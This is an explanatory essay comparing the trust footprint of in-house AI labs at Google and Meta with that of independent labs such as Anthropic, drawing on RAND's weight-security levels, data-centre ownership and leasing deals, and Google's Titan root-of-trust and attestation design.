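# Do AI labs inside Google and Meta need to trust less than independent labs?

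## What a trusted computing base is, and why labs want a smaller one

Companies train the largest AI models in data centers, buildings that hold many thousands of specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Some AI labs belong to a hyperscaler, a company that already runs data centers at very large scale. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and Meta has its own AI lab. Independent labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI have no such parent and have bought most of their computing capacity from other firms, though by 2026 Anthropic was also arranging data centers dedicated to its own use. Dedicated data centers seem to leave fewer outsiders near the models, which would make the models more secure. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab may have had this advantage for years, depending on who counts as an outsider and how much can go wrong with no outsider present.

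### What has to hold for the weights to stay put

A thief in such a building would most want the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, singles out weights because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Those prices are old, but a thief still avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Citing press reports about the French developer Mistral and about Meta, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that ranked among the most capable of its time.

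A computer system's trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware (low-level code inside a device that runs before anything else) and software whose failure or subversion would break the system's security. For a ring in an unlocked drawer, the equivalent is the apartment's electronic door lock and window latch, since a thief could take the ring if the lock accepted a wrong code or the latch gave way. Calling a part "trusted" means the owner has nothing to fall back on if it fails, not that the part is reliable.

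The trust footprint is the trusted computing base plus the people and organizations able to subvert it. In a rented apartment with a smart lock, those include the landlord, who has a master code, the regular cleaner, and the lock company, which can change the lock's software remotely. Buying the apartment removes the landlord from the footprint, but not the cleaner or the lock company.

### Smaller, and more secure

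A short list is safer because the failure of any item on it can compromise the whole system. Suppose a system relies on *n* parts, each with the same independent chance *p* of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 9.6% for ten parts and 63% for a hundred. Real attackers make the risk worse because they look for the weakest part. RAND makes a similar point about the routes to the weights. Money spent on keeping out malicious code does not make up for an employee who takes bribes, and a forgotten second copy of the weights undoes the protection around the original.

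People can also check only so much. RAND works mostly with a related idea, the attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker can get at a system. It mainly advises labs that face organized crime or disloyal employees to reduce that surface. It advises labs that face state agencies to go further, until specialists can harden and review whatever remains, often by hand. Labs are far from that point. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines, though the article he links for that figure is about Google's code repository.

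A smaller trusted computing base is not always more secure. One part with a 20% chance of failing is worse than ten parts with a 1% chance each. A lab that writes its own login system to avoid relying on a supplier has fewer parts to trust, but may well have raised *p*, the chance that a given part fails. RAND warns organizations with modest security budgets against this, because home-made tools are more likely to introduce new vulnerabilities than to fix known ones. It adds that modern cloud platforms come with a good deal of protection. An independent lab that takes over a data center for the first time also has little experience running one.

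Layers also complicate the counting. Putting the ring in a safe inside the apartment adds equipment that can go wrong, but a thief then has to beat both the door and the safe. Two independent layers that each fail one time in ten fail together one time in a hundred. RAND recommends more independent layers against stronger attackers, from two up to eight. The benefit depends on that independence. If one administrator can switch off both layers, that administrator belongs in the trust footprint and the two layers protect about as well as one.

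### Safe against whom

The value of a smaller trusted computing base depends on the attacker. RAND grades protection for model weights in five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and ties each to a class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the definitions of those classes, including their staffing and budgets.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of one operation |
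|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover |
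| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now call the levels WSL1 to WSL5, where W stands for weights, because they add a parallel scale for research ideas. The levels themselves have not changed.

The grades lower in the table are less certain. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, who largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. Nevo later wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation.

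SL3 is the most relevant level for comparing labs because it is the first to include insiders in its threat model. SL2 leaves them out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Insiders at SL3 include, for example, a technician with a badge and an administrator account, whichever company employs them.

### Why Anthropic wanted sites of its own

Independent labs' stated reasons for leaving the cloud have less to do with shrinking the trusted computing base than one might expect. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because in October 2026 it published its S-1, the prospectus that US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, based on the filing, that Anthropic buys computing capacity mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete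 with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first and could learn enough about its business and computing requirements to shape their own strategies. Its response is a program named Anthropic Direct, which it expects to account for a growing share of its computing spending and to pay off financially over the long term.

The reasons Forlini reports do not include weight theft. The closest is a worry about what business information suppliers can see.

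The security case for a lab having its own site therefore has to rest on something else, and RAND's upper security levels offer a basis because they include requirements for the building itself. SL3 includes routine sweeps for unauthorized devices. SL4 bans devices near the weights altogether and moves the critical protections into hardware, which RAND thought might change how companies set up data centers. A lab that rents capacity can ask its cloud company for these measures, but it can probably insist on them more easily in a building with no other users. That is a reasonable inference from the benchmarks and would give an independent lab a good reason to want its own site, but it is not evidence that Anthropic acted for that reason.

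The meaning of "its own" has also changed over the year. Early in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*, Anthropic was renting from cloud providers, planned to start leasing data centers, and had hired managers who had built them at Google. In June, *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (Babu, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the company planned to "lease and manage" its sites. Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for over one gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Based on these reports alone, an assessor would have listed Anthropic as the future operator, the organization that runs a site and its machines day to day.

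The prospectus suggests otherwise. According to Forlini, outside partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers on an ongoing basis, and Anthropic will lease what it needs from them. This deserves more weight than the June story, which relied on unnamed people describing preliminary deals, because a company is legally responsible for what it puts in a prospectus. Both accounts may still be true, since a partner could look after the building while Anthropic runs the machines inside it. "Managing" a data center can mean looking after the cooling and the guards, or it can include the servers, and the difference matters a lot for the security of the weights.

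An independent lab that wants its own sites will still mostly rent them. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

### The argument for in-house labs

An in-house lab, one that belongs to the same company as the operator of its data centers, looks well placed by comparison. The argument goes like this:

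1. A lab that rents capacity has to count the operator's staff and systems in its trust footprint.
2. A lab that runs its own facility can strike them off.
3. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have no outside operator, because their parent companies run the sites.
4. So their trust footprint should already be as small as a self-built facility's.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. Step 2 describes an ideal facility better than the ones Anthropic has arranged so far, which involve partners. The problem with step 3 is the word "outside", because an administrator who can read a machine's memory can copy the weights in it, even if they work for the same company as the researchers.

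Common ownership does change other things. The parent company has no motive to steal from its own lab, it can discipline its own staff, and the conflict of interest that Anthropic described to investors mostly disappears. RAND's SL5 benchmark even favors integration, since it calls for software and hardware that the organization develops internally or gets from an extremely reliable source, and Google designs its own AI chips. But a hyperscaler uses its data centers and software for many purposes besides training AI models, and every system or person that this brings within reach of the weights adds to the trusted computing base. A facility with one user may avoid much of that. Ownership alone doesn't show how much of it applies at Google or Meta.

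The slip from step 3 to step 4 is easy to make because the argument doesn't separate who owns a site, who runs it, and what the lab must trust there. Deeds and leases show who owns the site. An assessor can find out who runs it by asking who employs the people with keys and administrator accounts, and who gives them orders. What the lab must trust depends on the chips, code and access rights, and can be the same under very different owners.

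An assessor who knows who owns, funds and operates a data center may still not know what firmware will run on its servers or who will be able to log in to them. One of Anthropic's deals is an example. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic and GIC, the manager of Singapore's foreign reserves, to set up Theseus Infrastructure. Theseus will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic, its anchor tenant, meaning the main customer for whom it develops them. Funds managed by Macquarie will own Theseus together with GIC. The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* reports that Anthropic will not own, build or fund the buildings.

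Financing brings in more companies. For another set of Anthropic's sites, Epoch AI traced separate debts for the chips and the buildings. Broadcom conditionally supports much of the chip financing, and Google conditionally supports the building loans. Guarantors don't ordinarily hold administrator accounts, so most of these companies stay outside the trust footprint. They still matter because RAND wants labs at SL4 to vet their investors and others in positions of influence.

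Nevo proposes another arrangement for the most secure sites. The US government would own them, public-private partnerships modeled on the national laboratories would run them, and only vetted people who needed access for their work could enter. In his proposal, who owns a site, who runs it and who can enter it are separate choices.

At Google and Meta the same company may well hold the title and run the machines, which makes it tempting to read the trust footprint straight off the ownership. An assessor who wants to avoid that has to work from the site inward, since nobody can list the chips or the people before knowing whose building they are in:

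1. Find out, for each training site, who holds title, who runs it, and which other users share it.
2. List the chips and the firmware that the lab must trust there.
3. Follow a training job through the software platform that the lab shares with the rest of its parent company.
4. Count the people who could reach the weights, and note which of them would need a colleague's approval.
5. Check what evidence supports the security claims when the lab and the operator are one company.
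6. Compare the result with rented and self-run facilities, using the SL5 Standard of 2026 as one yardstick.
7. Decide whether a shared parent company shrinks the trust footprint, and against which attackers the difference counts.

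## Find who owns, runs and shares each training site

The argument for in-house labs rests on the assumption that Google and Meta run the data centers their labs use. They do run many of them, but by late 2026 both companies were also paying other firms to run machines for them, Meta on a very large scale. An assessor therefore has to go site by site, or contract by contract where a company hasn't said which buildings a contract covers.

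### What to write down for each site

Four facts are worth recording:

- Who holds title to the land and buildings. Announcements of joint ventures usually settle this, since investors want to know what they are buying.
- Who runs the site. The building (guards, power, cooling) and the machines (software, repairs, administrator accounts) need separate entries, because two companies often split the work.
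- Who uses it. Other customers belong here, and so do other parts of the parent company, such as a search engine or an advertising system.
- Which chips it contains. Whether the chips are trustworthy is a separate matter. At this stage they mostly help an assessor guess what a site is for.

Training sites are commonly run in one of three ways. A company may run both the building and the machines, put its own machines in a building that someone else runs (colocation), or rent cloud capacity, where the supplier normally runs everything and the customer logs in remotely.

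The assessor collects this information to learn who could access the frontier weights, meaning the weights of a company's most capable models, so each site also needs an entry for whether it holds them. A list of training sites would miss some sites that hold the weights, because a company also has to load a copy onto the machines that run the model for users. Those machines may be at a rented site that never hosts a training run.

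Public evidence on these points varies in reliability. A regulatory filing or a signed joint venture is solid evidence, but a deal that unnamed sources describe as close may fall through. Companies write filings and deal announcements with investors in mind, so they describe the money precisely and barely mention access.

### Google's own buildings, and the ones it shares

Google says it designs and builds its own data centers and protects them with biometric identification, metal detectors, cameras, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection (Google Cloud, 2024). These are the company's own claims, from an infrastructure security overview last updated in June 2024, and it warns that its practices may have changed since.

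Google also colocates some servers in other firms' data centers. At these sites, Google says it adds physical security and network connections that it controls to whatever the building's operator provides. The added security includes biometric systems, cameras and metal detectors that work independently of the operator's. Google still has to trust the operator, whose staff control the rest of the building, but a thief among them would also have to get past Google's security. An assessor would want to know who employs the people watching Google's cameras, because much of the benefit would be lost if one contractor guarded both layers.

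The building's physical security may matter more than the list of cameras suggests. Google encrypts traffic between workloads on its cloud infrastructure, but it grants exemptions for high-performance workloads whose traffic stays inside a data center's physical security boundary. Training a large model is a high-performance workload, since thousands of chips constantly exchange partial results. It's unclear from Google Cloud's overview whether the company exempts its own training runs. If it does, walls and guards protect that traffic in place of encryption, so it matters more who is allowed inside.

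Listing only "Google" as the user of a training site is also incomplete, even if Google owns the building. Google Cloud says its infrastructure spreads data from consumers, businesses and Google itself across tens of thousands of near-identical machines. Google sets machines aside only in some cases, such as for cloud customers who ask for them or for sensitive services like the system that assigns work to machines. A large training run probably takes over whole machines while it lasts, but other users' work may be running nearby on the same platform.

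Google Cloud's overview doesn't name the site where Google trains Gemini, its flagship model. Indirect evidence suggests that Google uses its own fleet of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, current and former researchers told a Bloomberg reporter that they compete with Google's search business, its cloud business and paying customers for the same TPUs. Andrew Dai, who left Google to found a startup, said that researchers have less to share when the company is training large models, and that one large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter. These accounts make most sense if the large runs and all other users draw on one pool of TPUs, but they don't show where those TPUs are.

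Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, has since said that DeepMind's research and frontier models get computing capacity from that pool first, and that Google then plans for its other businesses. He made the comments in an October 2026 podcast interview reported in EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), and acknowledged that this costs Google some sales in the short term.

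Having first call means that DeepMind gets capacity before others who want it, not necessarily that it has machines to itself. Google could honor that claim by giving DeepMind entire buildings, which would separate it from other users, or by running its jobs first on machines they all share. Pichai didn't say how much capacity research receives, and DeepMind's priority doesn't show an assessor who else can log in to the machines it uses.

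### The machines Google rents from SpaceX

In June 2026 Google signed a contract to rent computing hardware from SpaceX, so it may not train only on its own machines. *Why Google's SpaceX deal signals the rise of the AI compute landlord* (Mathur, 2026) reports from SpaceX's filing with the US securities regulator that Google will pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which many AI companies train and run their models, along with other processors and memory. At the full rate, payments from October 2026 to June 2029 would total about $30 billion, although the contract allows for a gradual start and early termination.

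SpaceX handles the operations, so this is rented cloud capacity with an outside company's staff near the machines. The parent of an in-house lab therefore doesn't always run every site the company uses.

Google's description of its controls in other firms' data centers doesn't cover the SpaceX contract. Google wrote it two years before that contract, about its own servers in other firms' buildings, whereas SpaceX runs the machines in this contract. Google may have negotiated similar protections, but an assessor who listed the same cameras and metal detectors in the SpaceX entry would be guessing.

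The SpaceX contract matters much less for DeepMind if Google never puts its weights on the machines. Mathur interprets the deal as temporary capacity while Google's own projects catch up with demand, but doesn't identify the workloads. Pichai said that Google had leased short-term capacity over the preceding year to help some customers. That could describe this deal, though EconoTimes doesn't connect the remark to SpaceX, and 33 months is long for a "short-term" lease. The chips also suggest cloud use, since DeepMind's researchers compete for TPUs and SpaceX is supplying Nvidia hardware. On this weak evidence, the machines seem likelier to serve cloud customers than to train Gemini. But Google might still run finished Gemini models there, which would put the weights within reach of SpaceX's staff, so whether the site will hold Google weights is unknown.

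### Rent that Google has promised to cover

The larger figure for Google's lease guarantees is much less relevant. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers that other firms own, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier. Google neither owns nor occupies these buildings. It has promised the lenders that it will pay if a tenant stops paying.

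Google guarantees these leases to sell chips. A young company that wants to fill a building with TPUs may struggle to persuade lenders that it will still be paying rent in ten years, and a guarantee from Google solves that. Google's chips then sit in another firm's building and work on the tenant's models. So the $44 billion may help someone assessing Anthropic, some of whose sites have Google's backing, but it is almost no help in locating DeepMind's weights. Google also hasn't spent that money on data centers. A site would need an entry as one of Google's own only if the tenant defaulted and Google decided to use the space it was paying for.

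| Google's site or contract | Title | Runs building / machines | Users | Chips | Google's frontier weights there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own data centers | Google | Google / Google | Google's services, its labs, cloud customers | TPUs, among others | Very likely, buildings unknown |
| Other firms' data centers holding Google servers | Other firms | Other firms, plus Google's checks / Google | Google, perhaps others in the building | Not broken down | Unknown |
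| SpaceX contract, from October 2026 | Not Google | SpaceX / SpaceX | Google (Anthropic also rents from SpaceX) | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs | Unknown |
| Sites whose rent Google guarantees | Other firms | Other firms / varies | Google's chip customers | TPUs | No sign of it |

### Hyperion and El Paso

Meta's two largest joint ventures are easier to fill in, because Meta had to explain them to investors. One is developing Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the venture and Meta would keep 20%, with the two sides sharing about $27 billion in development costs. In July 2026 Meta and the investment firm BlackRock announced nearly the same plan for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock's funds owning 80% of the venture and total development costs of about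 $14 billion.

Meta will lease both campuses from ventures in which it is the minority owner. At El Paso, it contributes land and unfinished construction worth about $2.3 billion, then rents the entire campus for four years, with four options to extend the lease to a total of up to twenty years. Meta (2026) told analysts that this arrangement lets it reconsider every four years how much computing capacity it needs.

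The development costs cover buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment, but not servers, which suggests that Meta will buy the servers itself. An investor with 80% of such a venture has a large claim on the buildings and equipment but probably none on the servers.

It is slightly less clear who will run Hyperion. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta will operate the facility and lease it long term, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) reports that Meta provides construction and property management. But Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised Meta, describes the venture's purpose as "developing, owning and operating" the campus, which would make the venture the operator. Both can be true if the venture has formal responsibility and pays Meta to do the work. The trust footprint depends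 on who does the work, so the entry should name Meta as the operator, with a note that it manages the property on behalf of a venture it doesn't control.

*The Clocks on One Building* (Perera, 2026) explains from Meta's quarterly filing that Meta leaves the Hyperion venture off its consolidated accounts. This does not mean that outsiders control the servers there. The accounting test depends on who directs the activities that most affect the venture's finances. Meta identifies these as remarketing the campus, negotiating with future tenants and selling buildings, and states that it has no power to direct them. Outsiders control what happens to the real estate if Meta leaves, but that does not by itself let them log in to a server.

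Neither campus is a frontier training site yet, so an assessment made today has to treat both as plans. Meta expects the first capacity at El Paso in 2028, and Perera puts the start of Hyperion's leases in 2029.

### A new owner with the same operator

The El Paso deal is a good test of the effects of a change of owner, because the venture was set up to take over a project Meta had already started.

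Legal ownership alone doesn't put anyone in the trust footprint. Suppose the owner of the apartment with the smart lock sells it to an investment fund and rents it back. The lock stays the same, so the fund joins the trust footprint only if someone gives it a code. A new cleaner would join it, because they can't do the job without getting in.

Like a cleaner, an operator needs access to do its job. Running machines requires physical access or administrator accounts, usually both, so changing the operator replaces one firm's people in the footprint with another's. The footprint changes even if every technician stays on under the new employer, because a different company now gives the orders and decides who has an account. The new footprint may be smaller or safer than the old one.

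At El Paso, Meta owned the land and the unfinished buildings before the deal and was managing construction. Under the deal, the venture owns them, while Meta provides construction management, administrative and property management services and will be the "initial sole occupant". None of this requires BlackRock's fund managers to have access to the site. As far as the announcement shows, the deal doesn't change who could physically access Meta's future servers, although 80% of the ownership has moved.

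Landlords and lenders usually keep some right to inspect the property, and this deal already involves outside engineers. Arup worked for Meta as independent engineer, and Turner & Townsend was BlackRock's technical adviser. An engineer checking the cooling plant has no reason to enter a server hall, but the lease terms on entry would have to guarantee that they stay out, and Meta's announcement doesn't cover those terms. It also doesn't cover whether the venture could replace Meta as property manager, which would change who operates the building.

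The word "initial" also matters, because Meta can leave after four years. If the campus is then worth less than an agreed value, which falls over time, Meta has promised to make up the difference on certain conditions. In the similar Hyperion deal, according to Perera, specified cases of non-renewal can trigger a sale process that has to begin promptly. Buyers would want to inspect the site, and Meta would have a deadline to remove or destroy every disk that had held weights before handing over the building. None of this makes leasing unsafe, but it gives the assessor a date by which to look again.

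"Sole occupant" also means only that one company uses the site, which may run several kinds of computing work. Meta says the campus will speed up its work on AI models and support its core business, so its social networks and its AI lab may well share the site.

Whether a company owns or leases a data center doesn't show how secure it is. Google runs outside customers' programs in data centers it owns, while Meta will lease El Paso and expects to be its only user at first. An assessor who rated Google higher for owning and Meta lower for leasing would get their order wrong on sharing. The word "leased" is even less useful in Meta's own accounts, where it covers both a campus that Meta's staff will run and space in a building that someone else runs.

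### The capacity other companies run for Meta

Meta's filings show how much it depends on others. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly report for March 31, 2026, lists about $183 billion of leases that hadn't started, covering data centers, colocation and some network infrastructure. It also lists $238 billion of contracts that Meta can't cancel, mostly for third-party cloud capacity and for servers, data centers and other hardware. By the end of September those sums had nearly doubled, to $355.7 billion and $454.5 billion, according to Delo.ua's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту*, citing Bloomberg. The roughly $825 billion total in The Business Times' *Meta to raise up to US$95 billion in equity* (2026) also includes up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that Meta may have to buy.

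We can't tell from these figures what share of Meta's computing happens on machines that others run, because the larger sum mixes cloud contracts with Meta's own server purchases. According to the March note, which names no suppliers, the $14.7 billion obligation shrinks if the supplier sells the capacity to other customers, so that supplier is evidently offering the same capacity to more than one firm.

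An assessor has to rely on the press for the names of the companies involved. The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) calls Meta a key customer of CoreWeave and Nebius, two "neoclouds", or companies that buy AI chips and rent them out. Meta's contract with Nebius is worth up to $27 billion, according to Infobae's *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (2026). Neoclouds run machines for their customers, so each company belongs in the trust footprint of any Meta job it hosts.

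The access that Crusoe, a company that builds and runs large data centers for AI, will have is harder to determine. *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Meta has signed for about 1.6 gigawatts at Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri, which is more than El Paso will provide. Crusoe's usual business suggests that it will run the buildings, but it could either hand the server halls over to Meta or run the machines as well. Which of these happens determines whether Crusoe's administrators can reach Meta's weights. Stan also mentions a campus deal between Crusoe and Google, which belongs in Google's table, though nearly every entry will be blank.

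Meta also rents computing capacity from Google. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) lists a six-year cloud deal from August 2025 worth more than $10 billion and a multibillion-dollar deal from April 2026 to use TPUs through Google Cloud. When Meta uses those machines, it is, much like Anthropic, a customer of a company it competes with in AI. Its lab then has to trust Google's staff and systems, even though Meta has data centers of its own.

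In early December 2026 Bloomberg reported that two more deals were close. One is a further contract with Google Cloud. In the other, Meta would rent about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, a new company that the investment firm Blackstone set up with Google. Blackstone put in $5 billion, and Google supplies chips, software and services. Faisal describes Crux as owning and operating its sites. Neither deal was signed then, and the terms could still change. Faisal and Infobae attach a five-year term to the Crux deal, while tradingcenter.it's *Meta tratta 375 megawatt con Crux AI* attaches it to the Google Cloud one.

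If the Crux deal goes through, the trust footprint would include both Crux, as operator, and Google, as supplier of the chips and software. Google's role would be easy to miss in the paperwork, which would show Blackstone as the main investor and Crux as the landlord. The contract would take up three quarters of the 500 megawatts that Crux plans to offer in 2027, so other customers may share its platform, though probably not many.

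| Meta's site or contract | Title | Runs building / machines | Users | Chips | Meta's frontier weights there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers it already runs | Meta or a landlord | Meta / Meta | Meta's products and its lab | Not broken down | Very likely, buildings unknown |
| Hyperion, leases from 2029 | Venture: 80% Blue Owl funds, 20% Meta | Meta / Meta, presumably | Meta | Not stated | Not yet |
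| El Paso, from 2028 | Venture: 80% BlackRock funds, 20% Meta | Meta / Meta, presumably | Meta, as "initial sole occupant" | Not stated | Not yet |
| CoreWeave and Nebius, existing suppliers | Supplier or its landlord | Supplier / supplier | Meta and the suppliers' other customers | Probably Nvidia GPUs | Unknown |
| Crusoe's two sites, reportedly signed in June 2026 | Not stated | Probably Crusoe / not stated | Meta, perhaps others | Not stated | Unknown |
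| Google Cloud, signed in 2025 and 2026 | Google or its landlords | Google / Google | Google and its cloud customers | TPUs in the April 2026 deal | Unknown |
| Crux AI, unsigned in early December 2026 | Crux | Crux / Crux, with Google's software | Meta, perhaps others | TPUs | No contract yet |

The last column is marked "unknown" because the reports on these contracts give power, price and duration, but not which models Meta will train or run at each site. Meta could be using the rented machines for advertising systems, experiments or running finished models, and keeping its best weights in buildings it runs itself. That would be sensible, but the scale of the renting makes it hard to assume. Faisal attributes the renting to Meta's need for computing power faster than it can build it, and a company short of capacity has a strong incentive to put its most important work wherever there is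 room. A cautious assessor would count each existing supplier as a possible holder of frontier weights until Meta rules it out.

This leaves the argument for in-house labs with a narrower claim, that Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have no outside operator at the sites where they train their best models. That may well be true, but defending it would require knowing which sites those are, and public sources don't identify them for either company.

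### If Meta takes in tenants

Google sells computing capacity to thousands of outside customers, while Meta has mostly kept its machines for itself, though this difference may not last. In July 2026, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Meta was building a cloud business to sell the capacity it doesn't need. The News International added that the plans were still being developed and could change. In December, Infobae still described Meta as exploring the idea, though chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had said it made sense.

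Meta rents machines from half a dozen suppliers, but it may also have reason to rent out its own. Data centers come online late and in large blocks, and Faisal reports that Meta's executives have considered whether they could end up with more capacity than they need. Renting out the surplus would recover some of the cost.

The effect on the weights depends on what Meta sells. It could give a customer a separate building with machines that Meta's lab never uses, which would leave the lab's trust footprint much as it is. Or it could sell time on machines that its lab also uses, as cloud companies commonly do, and customers' code would then run on the platform that trains Meta's models. Buying machine time doesn't make a customer an occupant under a property lease, so El Paso could run many outside customers' jobs while Meta remained its "sole occupant" on paper. An assessor filling in the table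 in December 2026 can still write "Meta" under users for El Paso, but should put the date next to it.

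## List the chips and firmware that must be trusted

Even if a company owns a building, runs it and shares it with nobody, the machines inside may contain other firms' chips and code. After identifying whose site it is, an assessor needs to list the machines' trusted computing base.

Google is the best example because it has published detailed accounts of how its servers start up. These accounts date from 2017 to 2025 and, like the description of its buildings, are the company's own claims.

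### What runs before the operating system

A server's main processor needs other chips and firmware to load an operating system. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes the usual sequence. A baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that configures the hardware, lets the main processor start. The processor runs boot firmware from a memory chip on the circuit board. The firmware finds a small program called the boot loader on the server's disk, and the boot loader loads the operating system.

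Each startup stage controls the machine while it runs and chooses what runs next. An attacker who alters the firmware can load an altered operating system, and security software running on top of it may never detect the change. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the altered firmware, which is stored on a separate chip.

A defense has to start earlier than the firmware does. Google uses Titan, a small security chip that it designed itself and has installed in its servers and network equipment. Titan is a root of trust, meaning a chip whose identity and first code everyone has to take as given, and from which the later checks follow. It sits between the main processor and the chip that stores the boot firmware, so it can read every byte first. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) gives the order of events:

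1. Titan holds the main processor in reset while it runs its own first code, which the factory fixed permanently in the chip.
2. Titan tests its own memory for tampering.
3. The first code checks the digital signature on Titan's firmware and loads it. (Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.)
4. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the server's boot firmware.
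5. If the signature is valid, Titan lets the main processor start.
6. The boot firmware configures the machine and loads the boot loader, which checks and loads the operating system.

Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, because it can tell which code the machine ran from the very first instruction.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the signing key approved a file. The file may still contain a bug or something an insider added before it was signed. Google keeps the key for Titan's firmware in an offline device that several people have to unlock together, which helps prevent one person from stealing it. But as Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) acknowledges, checks on software are only as good as the infrastructure that builds it. The systems that build and sign the code therefore belong on the list too.

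Google also can't write all of its servers' boot code itself. It has replaced much of the standard boot firmware with Linux, which removes a lot of driver code that an attacker could exploit. According to LinuxBoot, the open-source project behind this work, Google couldn't modify the two earliest stages because they depend so closely on the chips on the board. Code for those stages typically comes from the processor's maker. Titan can check that this code is the expected version, but Google still has to trust what the code does. This may differ on newer servers that use Google's own processors.

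### How a machine gets onto the network

Once a machine has started, it needs a credential (a key and certificate) that identifies it to the rest of Google's fleet, because other machines check the certificate before they exchange traffic with it. Google Cloud (2024) explains how it ties this credential to the software that the machine booted.

Each stage of start-up measures the next before handing over control, usually by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. Google encrypts each machine's credential and stores it on that machine's disk, with Titan protecting the key. Titan releases the credential only if the measurements match a policy listing the permitted versions. A machine that started the wrong software can't decrypt its credential, so it gets no work until an automated system repairs it.

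In Google's example, a kernel, the core of an operating system, has a newly discovered flaw. Google writes a corrected version B to replace version A, issues new credentials that only a machine running B can unlock, and revokes the old ones. Any machine still running A then has no valid credentials, even if an attacker deliberately kept it on that version.

The same method works for Titan's own firmware. Firmware version X can derive the chip's secret keys for every version up to X, but not for X + 1. If Google finds a serious flaw in version 7, it releases version 8 and binds the new credentials to the version 8 key. A chip running the old firmware can't derive that key, even if an attacker fully controls the firmware.

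Large servers complicate this because they contain several computers. The main processor may have one root of trust and a network card with its own processor may have another. Google therefore also uses attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software a machine has started. Before giving a machine a job, Google's scheduler can ask each root of trust for signed measurements, sending a random number with the request so that an attacker can't replay an old answer. The scheduler compares the answers with a signed policy for that machine, and only a machine that passes receives the job, the data and a short-lived credential for the task. Google says that most failures come from bugs in software updates.

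If Google trains Gemini under these rules, a server with tampered firmware should never receive the weights. Google's examples of jobs covered by the rules are customers' virtual machines and image processing for Google Photos. Google probably protects its most valuable models at least as carefully, but that is an inference. Attestation doesn't stop an administrator from misusing access that is part of the approved setup, or an approved program from copying weights to the wrong place.

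### Someone has to make Titan

Google designed Titan's logic in-house to reduce the chances of a hidden backdoor, according to Savagaonkar and Porter. But it still relies on an outside company's assembly and test plant, where each chip gets its identity in a locked room with cameras in all four corners and no people present while the machinery runs.

The process limits what someone at the plant could steal. Each new Titan chip generates its own secret and burns it into its circuits. Another Titan chip, which Google calls the Scribe, signs the corresponding public key without receiving the secret, and Google stores the signed key in a registry. When a server joins the fleet, Google checks its Titan chip against that registry. A thief who stole the Scribe would gain little, because it loses its signing key when the power goes off.

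An assessor should still list the plant and the firm that makes the silicon. Google has reduced what they could do, but it can't rule out a subtle change to the chip itself.

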